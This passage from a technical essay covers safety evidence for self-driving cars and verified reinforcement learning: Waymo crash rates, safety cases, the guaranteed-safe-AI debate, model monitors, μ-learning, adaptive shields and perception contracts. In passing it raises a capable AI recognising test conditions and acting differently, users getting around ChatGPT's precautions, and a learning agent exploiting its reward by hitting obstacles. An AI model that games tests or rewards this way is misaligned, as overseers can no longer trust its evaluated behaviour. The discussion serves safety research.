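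| What the miles should establish, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

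The last row allows for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Billions of miles are needed partly because the aim is to detect a 20 percent improvement, which is hard to tell apart from none. A car that causes 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers is much easier to recognise. An exact calculation gives it an 87 percent chance of driving 580 million miles with at most two deaths, which would be enough to show that it beats the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the last row fails for an improvement this large, giving 177 million miles when even a perfect car needs 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's study and two industry models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275 million figure is unaffected because Kalra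 and Paddock derived it from the binomial distribution.

### What driverless cars have recorded

At the time of the RAND study, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures through March add up to 220.6 million, so the fleet drove almost 51 million miles in three months. RAND's hypothetical 100 cars would need more than two years to drive that far.

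| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain such a gap. Rear-end collisions fell least, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169, while intersections had 15 against an expected 404. The counts include crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo car, which a proof about the car's own braking would not rule out either.

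These are the company's own figures, but they come from crash reports that it must file with the American road-safety regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, made the same kind of comparison at 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The comparison leaves out freeways, the cities have hardly any snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Some recent crashes may be missing from the serious category because Waymo classifies them from police reports, which it can't always obtain in time. The cars can also ask human staff for advice in confusing situations, so the figures describe the whole service and not just the software, which is an advantage for someone who wants to know whether the service injures people.

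The evidence for fewer injuries is therefore strong. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would only show that the rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the 2013 national figure. A single death would raise that limit to 1.75. The national figure is also only a rough comparison, because it counts people killed on every kind of road, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes on city streets.

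Testers can try to reproduce rare events in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation is a model, so this evidence, like a proof, depends on assumptions about cars and traffic.

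### Safety cases

Before Waymo releases software, it prepares a safety case rather than relying on past mileage alone. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and tests each candidate release against those criteria. It then uses crash data from the road to check whether the argument was right.

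A safety case can combine all the kinds of evidence discussed so far. For the stop-sign car, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No permitted command takes the car past the sign | dL proof |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | brake tests on wet and dry roads, with worn pads |
| The computer decides at least every 0.1 s | timing analysis and measurements |
| The car locates the sign accurately enough | labelled recordings and test drives |
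| Hazards outside the model are rare enough | operating data |

The proof makes testing easier because it relies on numbers such as braking strength, which a developer can measure by testing over far fewer miles than it takes to observe a fatal crash. A gap in any row weakens the top-level claim, however strong the other rows are.

Failure rates measured in one part of the argument can also be used in another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of redundant sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss a stopped car once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. Confirming each sensor's rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, whereas confirming the pair's rate directly would take about 300 million. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If only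 1 percent of the camera's misses happen in weather that also blinds the radar, both fail at least once in a million encounters, a hundred times the calculated rate.

Several standards shape these arguments. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for a self-driving vehicle must address. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, covers components that learn. RAVE is a checklist for comparisons of crash rates, and Waymo reports that work is under way to turn it into an international standard.

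### Carrying evidence over to new software

Fulton and colleagues call a purely statistical case for safety intractable, partly because every modification requires fresh evidence. They warn that fully autonomous systems might never reach the road if driving were the only way to obtain a guarantee. Such systems have since reached the road without statistical proof that they cause fewer deaths, because companies and regulators accepted other evidence.

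Some of that evidence comes from older software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would weaken the statistics. Studies of earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking have even pooled products from several manufacturers. Waymo could evaluate serious-injury crashes without pooling. Human drivers have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, so a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. The fleet covered that distance in under four weeks in the spring of 2026. However, passengers are riding in the cars while this evidence accumulates.

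For deaths, the proof side's reply largely holds. At the same pace, a single release would need about 16 months without a death or an update. An operator who shortens this by counting older miles has to argue that the new release isn't much worse than the old ones. If it could be up to twice as dangerous, the upper limit on its death rate doubles too. The operator can't tell from the old mileage whether two is the right factor, and needs tests of the new release or an analysis of what changed to justify it.

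A pooled record can also hide a bad release for some time. Suppose an update makes the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers. The expected number of deaths over the next 10 million miles would be 1.09, but there is a 34 percent chance of none, in which case the pooled record would look slightly better than before.

Limited mileage can support a stronger conclusion when it is combined with earlier evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes work on calculating how much a driving record adds to a developer's existing confidence. Suppose the safety case leaves a 10 percent chance that a car causes 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 90 percent chance that it causes 0.5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to 1.2 percent. Without the earlier evidence, the same miles show only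 that the rate is probably below 6 deaths per 100 million miles. The result is only as reliable as the initial 10 percent estimate, which may itself rest partly on a proof. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the traffic changes. The post describes it as useful mainly as a check, because some published safety claims turn out to be too optimistic even on that assumption.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

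Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests contribute to a safety case but expect them not to be enough for highly capable AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise test conditions and behave differently in them. Powerful AI would also change the world around it, so the test conditions would soon be out of date.

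They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. The stop-sign proof already has this structure, with the differential equations as the world model, x ≤ m as the specification and KeYmaera X as the verifier. The proposal would extend this structure to systems with general abilities, where the specification might be that no action of the system harms a human. Tegmark, a co-author, argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are.

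Most of the published criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proposals requiring a formal model of human biology would need about a thousand more years of microbiology. He welcomes using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

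Defenders answer that the critics attack a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's description of the proposal as a promise of zero failures, and points out that a specification may set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since their verifier may produce a proof, an upper bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as it gets more computing time. This answers the charge of promising certainty but not the objection about models, because a probability calculated in a world model is wrong if the model leaves out the way the harm happens. The proposal's definition requires the model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification.

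Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She sees a role for the approach where AI systems may no longer be safe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter on her post asked how anybody would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which is the hardest question for the proposal. The highway model can allow for anything the other car might do because physics limits how hard a car can brake. Nobody knows comparable limits on how people react to what they read. A model that allowed every reaction to every sentence would be sound, but only a system that never wrote anything would count as safe under it.

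In the same discussion, a commenter praised monitoring during operation but called it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That objection is weaker, because even a perfect proof depends on a model that a monitor can check. Another commenter thought parts of the plan could be saved, particularly the use of AI to improve software security.

A British government programme has since moved in that direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the plan changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international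 agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs.

Ammann has taken over as director, and cybersecurity is now the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme cancelled its second call for cyber-physical projects, but those from the first call will be completed. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and not to any failed proof, so it doesn't settle the argument with the critics. However, the programme will now provide less evidence about physical systems than its founders intended. Ammann still lists cyber-physical control among the possible applications. She concedes that a closed-form proof for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and looks to learned certificates instead. The programme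 is due to end in late 2027.

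## Does the proved model match the real world?

On a wet road, the stop-sign car can pass the sign even though its proof has no errors and its reaction time is only 0.1 s. At 10 m/s and 11.41 m from the sign, the guard lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s² for one more cycle, which brings it to 10.2 m/s with 10.4 m to go. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5 m/s², the car needs 13.0 m to stop, so it passes the sign at about 4.6 m/s.

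The proof holds for any positive braking strength b. With b = 4 m/s², the same guard would have required 14.02 m and kept the car safe. The mistake is the value 5, which somebody chose and KeYmaera X can't check. The differential equations can also be wrong. Fulton and colleagues point out that the guard follows from the solution of the equations, so if they don't describe the car, the guard is wrong too. They want autonomous systems to make such assumptions explicit and check them continually during operation.

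### What a model monitor can detect

The model monitor carries out this check. For the stop-sign car, the part of its formula that concerns the physics comes to

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ = v + at⁺ ∧ x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a(t⁺)²/2
```

Here a is the acceleration the controller chose, and the plus signs mark values at the end of the cycle. If the whole monitor formula is true, the last cycle was one of the runs the proof covers. Real measurements never satisfy an equation exactly, so developers usually add a bounded disturbance to the model, which lets the monitor accept a range of motions. A wider range causes fewer false alarms but makes the guard stricter.

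On the wet road, the monitor accepts the cycle in which the car accelerates, because the road has enough grip for the car to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the car moves as the model predicts. The mismatch appears only after one cycle of braking, when the model predicts a speed of 9.7 m/s but the car is still going at 9.8 m/s. The monitor correctly reports the mismatch, but by then the car needs 12.0 m to stop and has 9.4 m left.

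Even before the final acceleration, detecting the mismatch would have come too late, because a car at 10 m/s with the weaker brakes needs 12.5 m to stop and this one had 11.41 m. If it had braked fully for one cycle at 20 m from the sign, the monitor would have reported the mismatch with 19 m to go, when the car needed only 11.5 m to stop. The timing of the warning therefore depends on when the car first does something that reveals the error. Braking gently at 2 m/s² wouldn't have revealed it, since the wet road can still supply that deceleration.

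A model monitor checks only the variables in the model. If a cyclist swerves in front of the stop-sign car, the car's position and speed still satisfy the equations, so the monitor detects nothing until a collision changes the car's motion. Hunt and colleagues use a controller monitor but no model monitor, so their guarantee depends on the developer having modeled the dynamics correctly.

### Justified Speculative Control off its model

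Once the model monitor fails, JSC lets the agent choose any action. Fulton and Platzer explain that the system has then left the region where anyone knows which actions are safe. The guard's formula comes from equations that the latest measurement contradicts, so the guard might block the only action that would help.

In a refined version, the agent's reward changes while the observed motion deviates from the model. The agent then receives more reward the more closely the motion matches the model's prediction, which encourages it to return to conditions that the proof covers. In Fulton and Platzer's experiments, this reward brought the agent back quickly.

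Neither version keeps the guarantee, because JSC's theorem requires an accurate model. Returning to modelled behaviour may also be the wrong aim. On the wet road, the model predicts acceleration correctly but braking incorrectly, so a reward for agreement with the model would favour accelerating towards the sign. In their later review, Fulton and colleagues write that the reward seems to work where errors are small and intermittent, but they don't consider it a principled solution.

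For the stop-sign car, a developer could do better with a simple rule to brake fully whenever the monitor fails. That is the best response on a wet road, although a car that is already too close still won't stop in time. On a highway with traffic behind, no single response is best for every kind of mismatch. A guarantee still holds only if the developer can bound the deviation in advance, and that bound could have been part of the model from the start.

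### μ-learning: acting safely under several models

One way to avoid leaving the model is to prepare more than one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. Their algorithm, model update learning or μ-learning, repeats three steps in every control cycle:

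1. It discards each model whose model monitor rejects the last cycle.
2. It finds the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models accept.
3. It lets the learning algorithm choose one of these actions, observe the result and learn from the reward.

The stop-sign car could have two models, a dry one with b = 5 m/s² and a wet one with b = 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate under the dry model if it is at least 11.41 m from the sign, and under the wet model if it is at least 14.02 m away. It must satisfy both models at first, so it needs 14.02 m. If one cycle of full braking slows the car from 10 to 9.5 m/s, the algorithm discards the wet model, and from then on the car needs only 11.41 m to accelerate when travelling at 10 m/s. If the speed falls only to 9.6 m/s, the algorithm discards the dry model and the requirement stays at 14.02 m.

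A developer could also cover both roads with one cautious model. The earlier model with a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² does this, but it always requires 14.28 m, even on a dry road. With μ-learning, the car has to be this cautious only until it has tested its brakes.

The safety theorem assumes that one of the models in the initial set is accurate, in the same sense as in JSC's theorem. That model's monitor then accepts every observed cycle, so the algorithm never discards the model. Every action also satisfies the accurate model's controller monitor, because the algorithm allows only actions that are permitted under all surviving models. The system is therefore as safe as it would be under JSC with the accurate model alone, even if the agent doesn't know which model that is.

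The theorem also requires that, in each state, the surviving models all allow at least one action in common. The stop-sign car can always brake, but other systems may have no such action. For example, a car may have to keep moving under a model with a truck close behind it, but stop under a model with an obstacle ahead.

### Experiments that rule out models

The car learns nothing about its brakes if it never uses them. Fulton and Platzer therefore let the algorithm experiment by choosing an action that is safe under every model not yet ruled out, but for which those models predict different results. The stop-sign car, for example, can brake fully for a moment while the sign is still far away. Fulton and Platzer prove that if such an action exists in every state for every wrong model, the probability that a wrong model remains falls to zero over time.

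Without that condition, an experiment can rule out one model and still leave the agent unable to identify the true one. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, a variable x changes at a rate that could be 0, 5 or x itself. The agent can set x to 0 at any time but to 1 only at the start. Suppose the true rate is 0 and the agent starts with x = 0. The variable stays at 0, which rules out the rate 5. But the two remaining models both predict this, and the agent can no longer set x to 1, where their predictions would differ. The agent remains safe with an extra model left over, but it may have to obey restrictions it doesn't need.

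The finite list of models is a greater weakness. Suppose the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s². Both models predict the wrong speed, so strict monitors reject both, even though the wet model's guard would have kept the car safe. The published algorithm permits an action when every surviving model accepts it. With no models left, that condition holds trivially, so the algorithm permits every action. The agent is then in the same position as under JSC. A model that states a range, such as braking of at least 4 m/s², avoids this failure, but the developer still has to choose the range, and braking on black ice may fall outside it.

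### Changing a model together with its proof

Writing and proving many models by hand would take a long time, so Fulton and Platzer generate them from a few originals. A verification-preserving model update takes a dL formula and the script that proves it, and produces a new formula with a working proof. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the differential equations, adjusts the guard to allow for the worst disturbance, and changes the proof to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and requires the robot to keep away from the whole circle.

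Other updates in their library insert measured values for unknown constants or replace crude worst-case bounds with closer approximations. The most ambitious update starts without a model. It uses recorded data and a safety requirement to compute a set of linear differential equations, a controller and a proof that the controller keeps the system safe under those equations. The proof is again about the equations, so how well it applies to the real system depends on whether the recordings included the conditions that matter.

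Because updates take a lot of computation, Fulton and Platzer recommend applying them before the system operates. With updates, the theorem no longer requires the accurate model to be among the originals, as long as some sequence of the available updates produces it. If observations refute every model in the enlarged set, the overview *Safe AI for CPS* suggests switching to an unverified model as a last resort.

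Fulton and Platzer tested μ-learning on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the relative acceleration of the two cars. The factor changed between training episodes but not within them. In 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, μ-learning had no crashes and JSC had 204. The μ-learning agent also collected much more reward. In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection that had another car in it, then avoid a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step into the crossing. The algorithm restored the full set of models at the start of each stage.

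The 204 crashes show what can happen when a guard, even one backed by a theorem, relies on a wrong model. The absence of crashes with μ-learning is weaker evidence, because the researchers had included the true factor among the possibilities they prepared for the simulation. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works when its main assumption holds, but it doesn't test how often engineers would include the right model for a real road.

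### Estimating the unknown under one proof

A list of models works for questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a pedestrian will cross, but some quantities, such as braking strength, vary continuously. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues handle these with a single proof that leaves the exact values unknown and refers only to their bounds. As the system collects measurements, it tightens the bounds, and the shield allows more actions.

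In one model, a train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the controller's commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. If full braking commands a deceleration of 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s², the train will brake at 0.7 m/s² or more, and the guard uses this minimum. If later measurements show that θ is at least 0.9, the minimum rises to 0.8 m/s² and the train may brake later. The developer must prove that the invariant holds for all permitted bounds, that some safe action always exists, and that a tighter bound never makes a previously safe state count as unsafe.

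For example, suppose the developer of the stop-sign car knows only that b is at least 4 m/s². The car measures its deceleration during full braking, with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 m/s². The average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To keep the chance that the bound is wrong to at most one in 100 million, the shield subtracts 5.61 of these standard deviations from the average. If the average is 5 m/s², the results are as follows.

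| Measurements | Lower bound on b | Room needed to accelerate at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.00 m/s² | 14.02 m |
| 25 | 4.44 m/s² | 12.73 m |
| 100 | 4.72 m/s² | 12.03 m |
| 400 | 4.86 m/s² | 11.71 m |

At ten measurements a second, the car needs 10 seconds of full braking to collect 100, but it stops from 10 m/s in 2 seconds. It therefore needs five such stops, and the calculation assumes that the road stays the same throughout. If rain begins after the fourth, most of the measurements in the average come from before the road was wet.

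Feng and colleagues can also handle quantities that vary from place to place, if the developer knows how fast they can vary. For a train on a track of unknown slope, a measurement taken 50 m back still gives a bound on the slope's effect at the train's current position, but the shield must widen that bound by the largest change possible over 50 m, so older measurements are less useful. Using a few recent measurements is better on an uneven track with accurate sensors, and averaging many is better on a smooth track with noisy sensors. Their agents learned to make this choice.

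### The statistical assumptions

Each estimate could be wrong, so the shield keeps a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the developer tolerates. Each estimate uses part of this budget. For example, a budget of 10⁻⁶ is enough for 100 estimates like those in the table. When the budget runs out, the shield stops tightening its bounds. By the theorem, the system remains safe forever with probability at least one minus the initial budget.

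An agent that could see the measurements might invalidate this calculation by using only the favourable ones. If each of ten bounds has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the agent keeps only the most favourable, its chance of relying on a wrong bound can rise to almost 10 percent. The shield therefore hides the values from the part of the agent that decides which measurements to use. It also never uses the same measurement in two control cycles, because the first use may have influenced where the agent went next.

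The guarantee depends on facts that the developer must establish. The real motion must always be one that the model allows for some values of the unknowns. The measurement errors must be independent and follow the stated distribution, and the unknowns must either stay constant or vary no faster than the stated limit. A sensor that always reads 0.3 m/s² too high violates the assumptions about measurement error, and averaging more readings narrows the shield's estimate around the wrong value.

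The total risk the budget allows also depends on how often the system starts a new episode. In most of their experiments, Feng and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode. A taxi fleet that made a million trips a day with the same budget for each trip could expect up to one failure every ten days.

### What adaptive shielding achieved

Feng and colleagues compared agents with an adaptive shield, a shield whose bounds never change, and no shield in four simulated tasks. They ran one of the tasks, driving a train on unfamiliar tracks, under two conditions. All three agents received the same estimates, but only the adaptive shield used them to loosen its bounds. The figures are averages over three training runs.

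| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train that crosses one hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on uneven tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot that must find a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
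| Aircraft that meets an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. The unshielded agents still crashed after training in all but one of these settings. Adaptation recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shield, and nearly all of it in the aircraft task.

An agent may need to gather information on purpose. In the bridge task, a robot with a lamp has to cross a river without knowing where the bridge is. Under a fixed shield, it never crossed, because it could never establish that a step forward would land on the bridge. The adaptive agent learned to approach the bank, switch on the lamp and follow the river until it found the bridge.

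In the aircraft task, the intruder either follows the collision-avoidance rules or may do anything the model allows. The shield guards against the worst case until the intruder's behaviour identifies it as compliant, and then permits a gentler manoeuvre. This resembles μ-learning with two models. Feng and colleagues consider their framework more general because it also covers continuous unknowns and noisy measurements.

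Shielding added at most 15 percent to the training time. The tasks produced 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Somebody still had to write the models. The results support the claim that a cautious proof need not lead to permanently cautious behaviour. But as with μ-learning, the simulators conformed to the models, so the results don't establish that a real train's sensors or brakes would meet the assumptions.

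### Guarantees from learned dynamics

Some newer methods learn more of the model from data, so the developer needs to know less about the physics. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. It uses samples to compute a set of probabilities for each action that contains the true ones with high confidence. The shield then enforces the safety threshold for the worst probabilities in the set.

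Suppose a robot has slipped once in 100 attempts at a move, and the developer tolerates a 2 percent chance of slipping. The best estimate is 1 percent, so a shield that used that estimate would permit the move. But the data are compatible with a rate of up to 4.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, and a shield that accounted for this would block the move. In the paper's experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement, while the robust shields did not. Agents with robust shields also earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

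The paper proves that its shield is safe and no stricter than necessary for the learned set, under mild conditions. The learned set contains the true model with the chosen confidence, and if it does, the system meets its safety threshold. The method needs a finite set of safety-relevant states, so a developer applying it to a car would first have to divide positions and speeds into cells and justify that division.

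For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. A backup policy computed in advance takes over when the agent's action might be unsafe. The guarantee requires the model to be calibrated, meaning its real errors are as small as its stated uncertainty implies. *RECREG* (2026) has several versions with different guarantees. One estimates transition probabilities and checks a limited number of steps ahead, with statistical guarantees. Another uses a neural network to simulate future runs, and its guarantee also depends on calibration.

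Feng and colleagues object to Gaussian processes because the developer has to choose a kernel, a function that encodes how similar the dynamics are in neighbouring states, and they consider this kind of assumption nearly impossible to check by experiment. A brake engineer can test whether deceleration ever falls below 4 m/s², but would struggle to test whether a kernel is right. However, a learned model may describe effects that nobody could have written as an equation. The objection seems to me stronger for safety cases that depend on a few physical limits, as in braking.

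### Evidence that would settle the question

Checking whether the model matches a particular vehicle largely means measuring the values that the proof assumes, such as braking strength. If the car decelerates at more than 4 m/s² in all of 300 hard stops, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such stops would fall short of that rate. This holds only if the stops are independent and typical of the roads where the car will drive. Three hundred stops on one wet afternoon provide little evidence about braking with worn tyres or on ice.

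Even 1 percent is far too high for a car that stops many times a day. The developer can assume a braking deceleration well below anything measured, such as 3 m/s², but a car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 18.35 m ahead of it before it may accelerate. The developer can instead keep the car off the road in conditions where the limit might fail, but must then show that the car detects those conditions in time.

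A developer can gather further evidence by running model monitors on recorded drives to measure how often and how far the real motion leaves the model, and to check whether a safe action still existed each time. Ishii did this for Autoware's controller, using simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. He recorded them in a simple simulator and in one with a physics engine, then used a script to test each part of the proof's assumptions against the data. The vehicle reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

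A developer can use these numbers to work out how much margin the proof needs. A car that arrives at 10.8 m/s instead of 10 m/s takes 1.7 m more to stop at 5 m/s². But Ishii compared the model with simulators, and a real car would need the same comparison on real roads. The tests would have to include hard braking and swerving, because ordinary driving seldom reveals the limits the proof relies on. A developer who uses an adaptive shield would also need recordings to check whether the sensor errors are independent and how quickly the road surface changes.

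Such evidence can refute a model or make it credible for stated conditions, but it can't show that the model includes every hazard. For example, the swerving cyclist would not appear in any record of braking strength. Finding such omissions takes operating experience, reports of accidents and near misses, and tests of what the car does when no model fits.

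## Can a proof cover what the agent perceives?

An engineer can measure how hard a car brakes, because everyone agrees on what deceleration is. But no sensor measures m, the position of the stop sign. Fulton and colleagues point out that a real car has to work it out from camera images.

To prove that a network does this correctly, a developer must first state which outputs are right for which inputs. For the network that chose the acceleration, an inequality in distance, speed and acceleration was enough. For a detector, the statement would begin "whenever the image contains a stop sign", and nobody has a formula that picks out those images. A sign may be faded or half hidden by a branch, while a picture of one on the side of a bus shouldn't stop the car. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects. They think it may be impossible to write a specification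 for a learned component if its task involves a version of the Turing test.

The proposal to specify the whole car's behaviour makes the requirement easy to write, since x ≤ m is enough. But the car brakes only for signs it has detected, so a proof of that requirement still needs a premise about the detector.

### Distance errors and missed signs

If the detector's distance reading is wrong by at most e, the car can subtract e from every reading before it evaluates the guard. At 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s, the guard allows the car to accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.41 m away, so with e = 1 m the car needs a reading of at least 12.41 m. The true distance is then at least 11.41 m, and the original proof applies. However, the car may behave as if the sign were 2 m closer than it is, because the reading can be 1 m too low before the car subtracts another metre.

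No value of e covers a sign that the detector misses, because without a reading m the monitor has nothing to subtract e from and cannot evaluate the guard. The car can also detect a sign too late to stop. If it is travelling at 10 m/s and first detects the sign at 8 m, it passes the sign at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

The proof therefore needs the detector to report every sign accurately and in time. At 10 m/s, the report must come by the time the car is 11.41 m from the sign, because until then the car can accelerate for one more cycle and still stop. A false detection only makes the car brake, which is safe in the stop-sign model but may not be with a truck close behind.

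### Robustness to pixel changes

Verifiers can already prove that an image network is robust at a particular photograph. A network is robust at a photograph that a person has labelled "stop sign" if it gives that label to every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most a small number δ. This matters for safety because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image.

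A robust network can still perceive wrongly. One that outputs "no sign" for every image is robust, because no change to the pixels alters its output. The proof also covers only small pixel changes to photographs that someone has already labelled. As the car moves, the sign's edges shift in the image, and a pixel that showed pale sky may now show red, so the next frame can easily fall outside what the proof covers.

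Fulton and colleagues suggest deriving other specifications from the control task. One is object permanence. If the detector finds a sign 30 m away and the agent is approaching it at 10 m/s, the detector should still find the sign a tenth of a second later, at about 29 m. Such properties rule out some faults, but a detector that never finds the sign also satisfies this one. They are also hard to check with existing tools. Provers for hybrid systems handle time well but usually work with only 10 to 15 differential equations, while verifiers for image networks handle many more dimensions but don't model how one image follows another.

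### Verifiably safe exploration from images

Hunt and colleagues assume that the detector's error is bounded, and they build a learning system, verifiably safe reinforcement learning (VSRL), on that assumption. At each step, the detector extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects from the image. A controller monitor then checks the agent's proposed action against these positions, and VSRL replaces a rejected action with a randomly chosen safe one.

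The agent's policy still receives the whole image, so it can learn about things the safety model leaves out. In one test environment, the agent collects X-shaped objects and must avoid O-shaped ones. The detector extracts the positions of the agent and the Os, and the agent learns to find the Xs by itself. VSRL works from the images alone, whereas the shield for *Seaquest* needed the simulator's internal state.

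The detector needs very little labelled data. Hunt and colleagues took one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background, then generated training images by pasting the objects onto it in random places. They compared VSRL with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a guard. The table gives medians of at least four runs, with unsafe actions counted over all of training.

| Environment | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
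|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs and avoiding Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Following another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The agent can exploit the cleaning task by hitting obstacles. When it hits one, the obstacle disappears and new messes appear, which the agent can clean up for more reward. VSRL prevented this, but neither agent learned the task well, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward a competent agent would give up by staying safe.

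The safety theorem assumes that the detector misses no safety-relevant object and places each one within a distance ε of its true position. In the implementation, the detector lists an object only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to a location. An obstacle at 0.49 is left out, and the monitor approves actions as if it weren't there.

The theorem also guarantees only that the extracted positions are safe. For the real objects to be safe, the safety condition must include a margin for perception error. Hunt and colleagues' one-dimensional example allows an error of up to ε/2 and requires a gap of more than ε, which is enough even if the positions of the agent and the obstacle are both wrong by ε/2 in the worst direction.

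They call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. This is plausible for their own environments, where objects have a constant size and the detector was trained on pictures of the same objects and background, but the zeros in the table don't support the claim for a road in fog. They propose next applying tools from adversarial robustness to the detector, which would address small pixel changes but not an object hidden by fog.

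### Perception contracts

A perception contract states the assumption about the detector in a form that a proof can use and a test can refute. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of acceptable readings. Given an invariant R and a range of environments, it must satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment in the range, the real reading lies in M(x).
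- Correctness: in every state in R, whichever reading in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the system in R.

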